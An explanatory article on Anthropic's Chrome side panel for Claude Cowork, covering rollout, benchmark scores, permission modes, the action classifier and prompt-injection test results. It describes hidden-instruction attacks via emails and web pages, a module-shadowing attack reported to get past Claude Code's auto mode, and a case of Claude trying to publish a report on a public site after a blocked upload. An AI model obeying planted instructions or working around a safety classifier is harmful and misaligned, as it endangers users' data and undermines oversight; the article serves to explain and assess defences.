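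The announced changes mostly concerned the conversation that accompanies Claude's browser work, and added very little to what Claude can do on a web page. Claude could already click, type and use the user's logins in Chrome, and users had been able to start browser work from the desktop app since December 2025.

### Before and after

Cowork now saves conversations in the panel to the user's Cowork history, so the user can reopen them on another device. A new session still starts without the contents of the old one. But on 25 August Anthropic gave Cowork sessions in the cloud access to Claude's memory, a list of things Claude has retained from earlier conversations.

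Skills, plugins and connectors also work in the panel as they do in Cowork on the desktop, and 9to5Mac's *Claude’s Chrome side panel is now a full Cowork session* notes that they need no additional setup. This helps with tasks that are only partly on the web. For example, Claude can read an order in a supplier's portal and then find the related email through a mail connector, without opening the mailbox in a tab. It also creates a security risk, because Claude can now read an unfamiliar web page and access the user's mail in the same session. An attacker can try to make Claude use the connector as well as the browser by hiding an instruction on the page.

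A task can also move from the panel to Claude's other apps, with the conversation and its results intact.

### The invoice example, step by step

Anthropic illustrated the change with a budget spreadsheet that needs figures from invoices on several vendor portals. It described the example only briefly, but explains in its help pages what each stage depends on.

The user opens one of the portals in Chrome and asks Claude in the side panel to collect the amounts and dates. The session runs on Anthropic's servers from the start, and Claude can see the open tab immediately. The user needs only Chrome and the extension, so the desktop app can stay closed.

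Claude then opens the other portals in separate tabs and reads each invoice. The session is still on Anthropic's servers, but the pages load in the user's Chrome, and the extension sends their contents to Claude. The computer therefore has to stay on with Chrome open, although the user can work in another tab.

At this stage the user must also be signed in to a portal for Claude to read its invoices, and many business sites sign people out after a period of inactivity. By late November, Anthropic was offering Mac users a beta feature that works around this with the password manager 1Password. Claude requests the login, the user approves with biometrics (such as a fingerprint), and 1Password fills in the details without revealing the password to Claude.

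Once Claude has the figures, it builds the spreadsheet, so the user doesn't have to copy numbers between windows. It can do this in the session's sandbox without the browser, so the user could presumably close the laptop at this point.

Next, the user opens the same session in the desktop app to add files from the computer, or imports last month's budget and asks what has changed. The session stays on Anthropic's servers, and Claude can reach the local files only while the desktop app is open. Claude still has the invoice figures and the user's original instructions. With the old panel, the user would have had to take the results to a new conversation and explain the job again.

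If the comparison shows that an invoice is missing, Claude can go back to Chrome for it from the desktop app, but the user first has to enable Claude in Chrome for that conversation because it is off by default there. The user could also ask for the invoice from a phone. Claude could then fetch it only if the office computer was on, with Chrome running and the desktop app open and connected, because the portal logins are only in that browser.

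### Limits, and the way back to the old panel

The extension still runs only in Google Chrome on a computer, so there is no side panel on a phone, but the user can follow a session there in Claude's app.

Anthropic still blocks financial sites by default, including banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to its *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*. Someone who wants to check the invoices against payments from a bank account would have to download the statement and give it to Claude as a file. Since 5 November, individual subscribers in the United States have also been able to link bank accounts to Claude without the browser, through a beta feature called Personal Finance.

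Anthropic also warns that work in Chrome uses up more of a subscriber's allowance than ordinary chat.

The new panel also doesn't let users record a task for Claude to repeat. They can do that only in the old panel, which Anthropic now calls the classic panel. Recording would suit a job like collecting invoices from the same portals every month. The nearest substitute is a skill, but that requires written instructions, and many people find it easier to demonstrate a procedure than to describe it.

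Users can return to the old panel by opening the three-dot menu in the upper right corner and choosing "Switch back to classic".

### How far the rollout got

Only Max and Team subscribers had the new panel on the first day. Enterprise customers had to wait for an administrator to turn it on, and Pro subscribers for a gradual rollout.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced when it finished the Pro rollout, and its help pages indicate the date only roughly. An earlier version of one page described the side panel as a beta that was "rolling out to Pro plans". In late November, Anthropic still wrote that Pro users would get the Cowork panel "as the rollout reaches you". By early December, its troubleshooting page listed Pro alongside Max, Ultra and Team without that qualification.

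That would put the end of the rollout more than three months after the announcement, but it may well have come sooner, because the late-November page contained outdated text. It still described the browser built into Claude's desktop app as arriving "this week", although Anthropic had released it on 26 August. Somebody must have updated the page since then, because it mentioned the Ultra plan, which got its name only at the end of October. The remark about Pro could also be out of date. Pro subscribers seem to have had the new panel by December.

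These dates are easy to confuse with the extension's own. Pro subscribers could install the extension from December 2025, and on 26 August Anthropic declared it generally available on every paid plan. A Pro subscriber with the extension could still have seen the classic panel that day.

### How well Claude completes web tasks

In its August announcement, Anthropic gave no success rate for the invoice example or for browser work in general. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in which models operate websites and other software, but none of the benchmarks discussed here tested the side panel.

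OSWorld 2.0, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is one of the more demanding benchmarks. It has 108 long tasks on 31 websites and in professional desktop programs. The researchers host the websites themselves, so the pages don't change between tests. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person needs a median of roughly 1.6 hours per task. An AI agent takes more than 300 steps on average, according to Snorkel AI's (2026) summary of a September talk by the lab's Mengqi Yuan.

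Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The benchmark's stricter score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints the agent passes per task. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* gives these results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released less than three weeks before the new panel. "Effort" is a setting for how much work the model puts into a task.

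| Effort setting | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Extra high | 33.33% | 73.11% |
| High | 36.89% | 68.92% |
| Medium | 33.01% | 64.85% |

Even at maximum effort, Opus 5 left more than half of the tasks incomplete. This was still the best result on the leaderboard, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25%, and well above the best score in the benchmark's original paper, 20.6%. The lower three settings differ only slightly, since one task is worth almost a percentage point. Anthropic used medium effort as the default when it tested Cowork's resistance to attacks in August, so the bottom row may be closest to what most users get.

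The two scores together also show that Opus 5 passed about 60% of the checkpoints in the tasks it didn't complete, since each completed task counts as 100% in the partial score, which averaged 77.67%. An office worker might prefer a task that fails outright. If Claude stops at a login page, the user knows something is missing, but a budget with nine correct invoices and one from the wrong month looks finished.

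Newer models do better. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports gains over Opus 5 in computer use. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the following partial scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark:

| Model | Partial score |
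|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 79.5% |

The top figure includes credit for checkpoints passed in incomplete tasks, so it doesn't show that Claude completed nine tasks in ten. Anthropic's comparison leaves out the share of tasks that each model completed. If Fable 5.2 also passed 60% of the checkpoints in its incomplete tasks, it would have completed about 73% of all tasks. This is a rough guess, because the two versions of the benchmark may not be equally hard, and a better model may get further in the tasks it fails. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest effort, which uses more of a subscriber's allowance.

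Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, which Anthropic lists under business workflows. That was up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1 but below Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%.

The websites in OSWorld may also lack some of the problems of live ones, such as pop-ups and pages that change without warning. Browser Use, a company that sells tools for browser agents, found in its initial tests that Claude Fable 5 was clearly better at finishing complex browser tasks and getting answers out of messy web pages. It presumably ran the model with its own tools, not Anthropic's extension. The company also has some interest in showing that browser agents work, although it did write that Fable cost far more than any other model.

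According to Browser Use, browser agents often fail through simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong search result, overlooking a condition, losing a page or answering before they have enough evidence. Fable 5 made fewer of these mistakes than other models. These are also the mistakes to expect with invoices, where Claude might miss a credit note or confuse the order date with the invoice date.

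Anthropic's example is probably easier than most OSWorld tasks because it involves a few sites, the user can say exactly which figures to collect, and reading an invoice is simpler than operating professional software. Claude may well get it right most of the time. Given the scores, a user still has good reason to check the amounts against the invoices before sending the budget to anyone, which uses some of the time Claude saves.

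### The press response, and a common misreading

The first reports were mostly favourable and relied on Anthropic's description. Engadget called the change a helpful upgrade for people who do a lot of their work in Chrome, particularly with tools that have no official link to Claude. 9to5Mac wrote that it closed a gap in Claude's browser workflow. Neither reported trying the panel. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser* was apparently not based on a trial either, judging by the rest of its headline, "and I might finally use it now".

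Some reports got details wrong. Crónica Viva's *Anthropic integra Claude Cowork en panel lateral Chrome* (2026), for example, presented the extension itself as new, although it was almost a year old.

Belfiore (2026) was warier in *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*, a report for the French technology site Clubic. Belfiore reminded readers of two unpatched flaws in the extension that could make Claude read a user's Gmail or Google Docs without a genuine click from the user. Belfiore suggested that Anthropic had looked into the problem and was now adding a safety check. But Anthropic presented the check as a defence against prompt injection and didn't mention those flaws in its post. The check compares Claude's actions with the user's request, so it is unlikely to help much if the request is forged.

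TechRadar misunderstood the same check in a way that matters more to users. It reported that users would have to approve every major step themselves, including form submissions, messages and downloads. But Anthropic had said that in the "Automatically approve" mode, a separate automated check reviews such actions and blocks any that don't match the request. If the check finds nothing wrong, Claude submits the form or sends the message without asking. 9to5Mac and Belfiore described this correctly.

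Claude still asks before some actions, including purchases and sharing personal data, which may be where the confusion began. Anthropic has not made it very clear which actions need the user's approval. By late November it was promising on its product page that "anything you can't undo" would wait for the user. A sent message is usually hard to take back, yet Anthropic's announcement had listed messages among the actions that the automated check can approve.

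Anthropic made "Automatically approve" the new panel's starting mode, so users may not get a last chance to stop a badly worded email to a supplier. TechRadar's account would lead them to expect one. Users who want to approve more of the steps themselves have to change the setting.

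## How Claude's actions are approved and checked

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes, which determine who reviews ordinary steps such as clicking or typing. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user chooses "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" or "Skip all approvals" from a menu in the message box. A few limits apply in all three modes.

### The three permission modes

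In "Manually approve", Claude waits for the user's decision before each action. In the Cowork panel, the user can allow the action once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse. In the classic panel, the user instead approves a plan in advance, as in the 2025 beta. The plan names the websites Claude wants to use and the approach it will take. The Cowork panel has no such plan, though Claude may ask a question or two about the task before it begins.

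In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude keeps working while a separate AI model, the action classifier, blocks any step that looks unsafe or doesn't match the user's request. Claude asks the user only when something needs a decision.

In "Skip all approvals" mode, neither the user nor the classifier reviews Claude's steps. Anthropic recommends it only to people who completely trust everything involved in the task, which is hard to do on the open web.

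Connectors have a permission setting of their own. For each tool in a connector, such as one that sends mail, the user can choose "Always allow" or "Needs approval", among other options. Anthropic describes how this setting combines with the three modes:

| Mode | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Claude asks the user | Runs |
| Automatically approve | Runs unless the classifier flags it | Runs without the classifier's check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
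| Skip all approvals | Runs | Runs |

Someone who chose "Always allow" for sending mail, perhaps only to stop the prompts, may therefore have also exempted that tool from the automated check. Anthropic is gradually introducing a stricter option, "Always ask", which makes Claude ask before each use of a tool, even in "Skip all approvals". Anthropic suggests this option for tools that send email, but describes no equivalent for a single button on a web page.

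The Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve", so the classifier reviews individual steps unless the user changes the mode. The panel remembers any change. Cautious users therefore need to select "Manually approve" only once, but someone who picks "Skip all approvals" for one harmless job will start the next job without checks too.

Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code on 14 August, two days after the new panel appeared. In late October it began doing the same in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Anthropic says that on Enterprise plans, new Cowork tasks still start in "Manually approve" everywhere except the Chrome panel, although an employer can change the panel's default.

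### From the web page to the click

Suppose a bookkeeper has a supplier's email open in Chrome and asks Claude to draft a reply accepting a later delivery date. The email contains hidden instructions for Claude to forward recent invoices to an outside address.

The first safeguard, Anthropic's list of blocked sites, applies before Claude reads anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the list probably has gaps, and its help pages are inconsistent about financial sites. Anthropic writes in its safety guide that Claude asks for permission before opening them, but its troubleshooting page includes them among the sites blocked by default.

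Webmail isn't on the list, so the next safeguard is site permission. Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, which covers safeguards that both of Claude's browsers share. On some sites it asks before every action. It is less clear how often Claude asks about a new site in automatic mode, because Anthropic also lists moving to a new website among the steps the classifier reviews. In any case, the bookkeeper has good reason to let Claude into the mailbox, and the danger comes from a message that a stranger can send there.

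Claude now requests the text of the email. Before the text reaches Claude, a probe scans it for passages that look like an attempt to redirect an agent. If the probe detects one, the system adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The email stays in the conversation because Claude needs the supplier's new date to write the reply.

The next safeguard after the probe is Claude's training. Even if the probe misses the hidden sentence, this training should lead Claude to treat it as part of the email and not as an order, write the reply and leave the invoices alone. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and improve the other safeguards.

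If Claude tries to forward the invoices anyway, the action classifier reviews the step before it runs. The classifier should block it because the bookkeeper asked for a draft reply, which doesn't involve forwarding invoices to a stranger. Typing the reply matches the request, so it goes ahead without Claude asking for approval. The panel uses the same mechanism as Claude Code, where the classifier's default rules also block browser actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

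Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier's design. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes the files and web pages that Claude has read, along with Claude's own explanations, so that neither hostile text nor Claude's arguments can influence the decision. In the email example, the classifier wouldn't need to see the hidden sentence, because forwarding the invoices doesn't match the user's request. The separation is less strict in a browser. When Claude clicks at a position on the screen, the check can see the latest screenshot, because the position means little without a view of the page.

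The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, slower stage, where the model reasons about them. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

Anthropic tells the classifier to read the user's permission narrowly. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Small differences in wording can therefore matter. If the bookkeeper asks Claude to draft a reply, sending it goes beyond the request, but a request to answer the supplier probably covers sending, so Claude may send the email without asking again.

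In Claude Code, users can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload code changes), and the classifier will block actions that violate it. An instruction not to send anything may work the same way in the panel. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose such a limit when it condenses a long conversation.

The last safeguard is that Claude must, in every mode, ask the user before taking certain actions. For example, if the bookkeeper later wants the supplier's email permanently deleted, Claude has to ask before deleting it.

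This checking takes time and computing power because another model has to read part of the conversation before a step can run. Anthropic warned in an older copy of its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* that automatic approval used more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes, but it has since removed that sentence. On 7 August it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's work. It may have done the same for the panel, but the guide doesn't make this clear.

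### After a block

After a block, Claude normally continues the task by looking for a safer way to finish or asking the user. In the email example, it can go on with the draft. A wrong block usually leads to one extra attempt.

Anthropic instructs Claude to respect the block and not look for a way around it, because an agent's workaround can be worse than its first attempt. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

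A similar problem can arise when people refuse a step themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. This can feel like overreach if the person objected to the purpose of the action, not just the method. Telling Claude the reason after clicking "Deny" can help.

If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking for permission at each step. In Claude Code this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic gives no numbers for the Chrome panel.

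### What needs consent and what Anthropic forbids

Anthropic lists four kinds of action that need the user's explicit permission in every mode:

- changing permission settings
- granting authorisations, such as giving another app access to an account
- entering potentially sensitive information into websites
- permanently deleting emails, files or messages, or emptying the trash

It forbids the following whatever the user permits:

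- making purchases or other financial transactions
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- giving investment or financial advice
- carrying out trades or investment transactions
- modifying system files
- completing instructions from emails or web content

The safety guide adds two more: getting past captchas (tests meant to keep bots out) and collecting images of faces.

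Anthropic's ban on following instructions from emails presumably applies only to instructions the user hasn't endorsed. Read literally, it would also rule out ordinary requests such as "do what my manager asks in this message".

Anthropic contradicts itself on purchases. In its announcement of 12 August, it wrote that Claude "still asks before" making one, which implies that Claude can buy something if the user agrees. In the permissions guide, Anthropic prohibits purchases outright. The guide is more recent, since Anthropic revised it after the Ultra plan got its name in late October, and it still includes the ban. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends manual approval for actions that are hard to undo, "like sending messages or making purchases", which would be odd advice if Claude could never buy anything. Users should expect Claude to stop at the checkout, but it would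 be unwise to rely on the ban and leave Claude unsupervised with a full shopping basket.

The guidance also conflicts on smaller points. The permissions guide allows entering sensitive data with consent, but the safety guide prohibits it. The older copy of the permissions guide prohibited permanent deletion, but the current one requires only consent, as was already the case for files in Cowork.

It is also unclear whether Claude always asks before downloading a file. Anthropic writes that Claude asks even on sites where the user has allowed everything, but its August announcement gives downloads as an example of what the classifier reviews in automatic mode. Anthropic also doesn't explain what keeps Claude within the limits in "Skip all approvals", where nothing checks its actions automatically. The limits probably depend at least partly on Claude's training.

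### The argument over automatic approval

The main argument for automatic approval is that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence of this by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

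Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

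Only six testers refused a command that the classifier had allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so human review as these testers practised it would have added almost nothing.

However, the testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. People may take more care with their own mailbox. Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This is consistent with the test results, but the users had chosen their own modes. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some of the difference.

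Outside research supports the claim about fatigue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older studies which found that few people read or understand permission screens when installing an app, and that many accept consent dialogs out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action.

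An automated check may not be better than a person who pays attention. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version of the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted on its employees' behalf. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

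Anthropic has since improved the classifier, reducing its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In Anthropic's August tests of the browser, almost no prompt injections got past the combined safeguards. But the classifier doesn't have all the information about what matters to the user, so an email that accepts the wrong delivery date may look exactly like what the bookkeeper asked for.

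Automatic approval is also hard for users to inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner studied 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on opaque automated review. Users remain responsible for the result whichever they choose.

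The evidence favours asking people less often and about things they can judge. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users probably reject many of those plans because of the approach, not safety, but the rejections show that people read the plans. A plan for a browser task would show the bookkeeper which sites Claude intends to use, usually before Claude has read much that could mislead it. The classic panel offers such a plan in manual mode, but Anthropic left it out of the Cowork panel. Restoring it would add one question per task, and the classifier would still check the steps that follow.

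Anthropic advises switching to manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar sites and anything that is hard to undo. For the supplier's email, the bookkeeper could let Claude draft it in automatic mode, then read the draft and press "Send" themselves.

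## 26 August 2026: general release and new attack tests

On 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began, Anthropic took Claude in Chrome out of beta and declared it generally available on every paid plan. Little changed that day for people who already had the Cowork panel, since they had been using automatic approval for two weeks. Anthropic was slow to update some help pages, and its safety guide still described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser" after the end of October.

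Anthropic wrote that its defences against prompt injection made it confident enough for the release, and it supported this with results from two attack tests. In both tests, Claude worked inside Cowork and came across web content with hidden instructions.

### The retired test

The older test dates from the pilot. In November 2025, 1.4% of its attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of the time. By August 2026, none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the probes and the action classifier switched off.

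Anthropic retired the test because every new model passed it, so it couldn't show whether the next one was better or worse. The zero reflects real progress, but mostly against techniques that Anthropic already knew and had trained its models to resist. The same models did much worse on some of the attacks in the replacement test.

### Attacks by professional red-teamers

For the new test, Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers, security specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Anthropic describes these attacks as stronger than the old ones. The table gives the success rate of the attacks the model encountered.

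| Model | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

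Opus 5 resisted these attacks far better than Opus 4.5, and with the current safeguards none got through. The November probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 by only about a twentieth on these new attacks, whereas the safeguards of the same month had cut it from 8.0% to 1.4% on the familiar attacks in the old test. Anthropic has since trained the probes on more types of attack.

Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in "low-severity scenarios", which it didn't describe.

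Anthropic also gave no sample size in August, but its July system card for Opus 5 describes what is almost certainly the same test. That test uses professional red-teamers' attacks on Claude working in Cowork, and the rate for Opus 5 was 3.70%. It has 129 web environments, none of which Claude sees in training. The attacker gets ten attempts in each, 1,290 in all, and a program in the environment checks whether the attack worked.

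The next table gives the results with thinking on. "Auto mode" is the combination of probes and action classifier that the panel uses for automatic approval.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
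| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Progress was less steady than the August figures suggest. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet nearly a third of the attacks succeeded against it. Mythos 5 did only slightly better, and it is the same underlying model as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected organisations. So the same underlying model withstood every attack in the old test without any help, but almost 30% of the attacks in the new test succeeded against it. The zeros for auto mode could be just as specific to the test.

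The figures are also strong evidence that the safeguards work. Roughly 790 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 together without the safeguards, and only one succeeded with them. The zero for Opus 5 is weaker evidence, because only about 48 attempts succeeded against it without the safeguards.

These results apply only to automatic approval. The system card gives no browser results for "Skip all approvals", where the probes work without the classifier. In a related test, where Claude operated a whole computer, probes alone reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, so the browser rate may not be near zero for people who skip all approvals.

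The Decoder's headline, "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection", is more optimistic than the evidence allows, though the article does cite OpenAI's December 2025 admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

As in November 2025, the August results count an attack only if it reached the model. Suppose an attacker plants 100 attacks, 50 reach Claude and 9 succeed. The published rate would be 18%, although only 9% of all the attacks succeeded. Anthropic notes that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, so the 17.6% rate for Opus 4.5 somewhat overstates how often an attacker would have succeeded against it. For the version of the test in the system card, Anthropic chose environments where the attack always reaches the model.

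The thinking settings also changed. Anthropic ran the November 2025 tests without extended thinking, but Fable 5 can't work without thinking, so the August results include it. The newer models used adaptive thinking, their current default, at medium effort. Opus 4.5, which doesn't support adaptive thinking, used the older extended thinking. This change is hard to correct for because thinking can help or hurt. In the browser test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without. In a coding test, it was 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without.

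Anthropic also had to replace the grader, because the model that judged the November attacks was no longer available. It now uses a more capable grading system and reviews successful attacks by hand, which reduces the number of failed attacks counted as successes. Some of the improvement since November may therefore come from stricter grading.

It would also help to know which models the red-teamers used to develop their browser attacks, because an attack refined against one model tends to work best on that model. Anthropic calls a Google model's results in another benchmark "not directly comparable" for this reason, since the attacks came from a competition that included the model. If the red-teamers developed their attacks on Opus 4.8 or a similar model, that would explain part of Opus 4.8's poor result.

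The safety guide also gives an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%", but that figure is for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. It is unclear which test the figure comes from. It matches Opus 4.8's result with auto mode in the red-teamers' test, which was one success in 1,290 attempts, or 0.078%. But Anthropic describes the guide's test as one that combines known effective techniques, which sounds more like the retired test.

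### What 0.3% and zero mean

The evidence that Claude can resist prompt injection consists largely of attack success rates, and small rates are easy to misread.

Take the 0.3% for Fable 5. If each attack succeeds independently with probability 0.003, it fails with probability 0.997. The chance that 100 attacks all fail is 0.997^100, or about 74%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

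1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%.

After 231 attacks, it is more likely than not that at least one has succeeded. One person may never face that many, but a company with thousands of users might.

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero either. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to ask how high p could be before this chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

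p ≈ 3/n.

None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. By the statistical rule of three (3/n), the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.23%, or one in 430, at 95% confidence.

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may also be chance. If Fable 5 also faced 1,290 attempts, 0.3% is about four successes. If the two models were equally resistant, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four were against Fable 5. Another possible explanation is that some attacks reached Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it had Opus 4.8 answer instead whenever the misuse safeguards flagged a query, and hidden instructions might well set off those safeguards.

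### Where independence fails

All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, but the system card shows that successes cluster. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, ten attempts per environment should have breached about 40 of the 129 environments. Only 11 were breached, and more than four in ten attempts in those environments succeeded. Successes were even more concentrated in the computer-use test, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. With equally likely successes, about nine scenarios would have been breached.

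So most set-ups in these tests are very safe, and a few are very vulnerable. The 26% above is a fair estimate for 100 attacks drawn at random from the test's mixture, but a poor one for 100 attacks on the same page, where the attacker will probably either fail every time or succeed early.

Finding zero successful attacks is also less reassuring because the attempts were clustered by environment. Ten attempts in one environment provide less information than ten attempts in ten environments, so counting environments is more cautious than counting attempts. With n = 129, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3%, so up to about one environment in 43 might still have a weakness that ten attempts would expose. The estimate covers only environments and attacks like those in the test, and real attackers can try other attacks.

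### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than one who repeats them. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks get past defences.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show that repeated attempts made attacks in a graphical interface much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed. If the attempts in the graphical interface had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. But in some set-ups every attempt failed, which fits the clustering in the later tests.

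Anthropic argues that tests of this kind are harsher than reality because the attacker can practise on the scored scenarios and gets many tries, whereas a criminal normally doesn't know how the target has set up Claude and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about attacks on one company, but it is less convincing for Claude in Chrome because anyone with a paid plan can install the same extension and rehearse in private before putting the finished attack on a public page.

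Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive too, but it doesn't say whether the red-teamers could keep revising their attacks against the action classifier. If they only supplied finished attacks, which Anthropic then ran ten times each, the zeros come from a much easier test, in which nobody designed the attacks to get past the classifier.

Outsiders have filled some of this gap. Gray Swan created the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. In a competition, participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment, in 28 scenarios involving coding, software tools and operating a computer. The final set has 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

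| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. That makes Claude's lead more impressive. But the benchmark isn't specific to browser agents. Its ranking also differs from the one in Anthropic's browser test, where Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model and Mythos 5 one of the weakest, so a good score in one setting is evidently a poor guide to performance in another.

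There is little to compare Claude's browser injection results with. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic breaks its results down by setting and that other developers don't. Publishing a 31.5% failure rate makes Anthropic's products look worse than those of competitors who publish nothing comparable.

### A targeted attack on auto mode

On the day of the general release, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), described an attack on Claude Code, which uses the same mechanism to approve actions. The user only asked Claude to summarise a website, but the attacker's code ran in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials with Opus 5 in auto mode.

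The attack relied on module shadowing. Python programs load ready-made modules by name, so a planted file with the right name can take a module's place. A command that looks routine then runs the attacker's file. This may be how the attack got past the classifier, which normally doesn't receive the contents of files that Claude has read.

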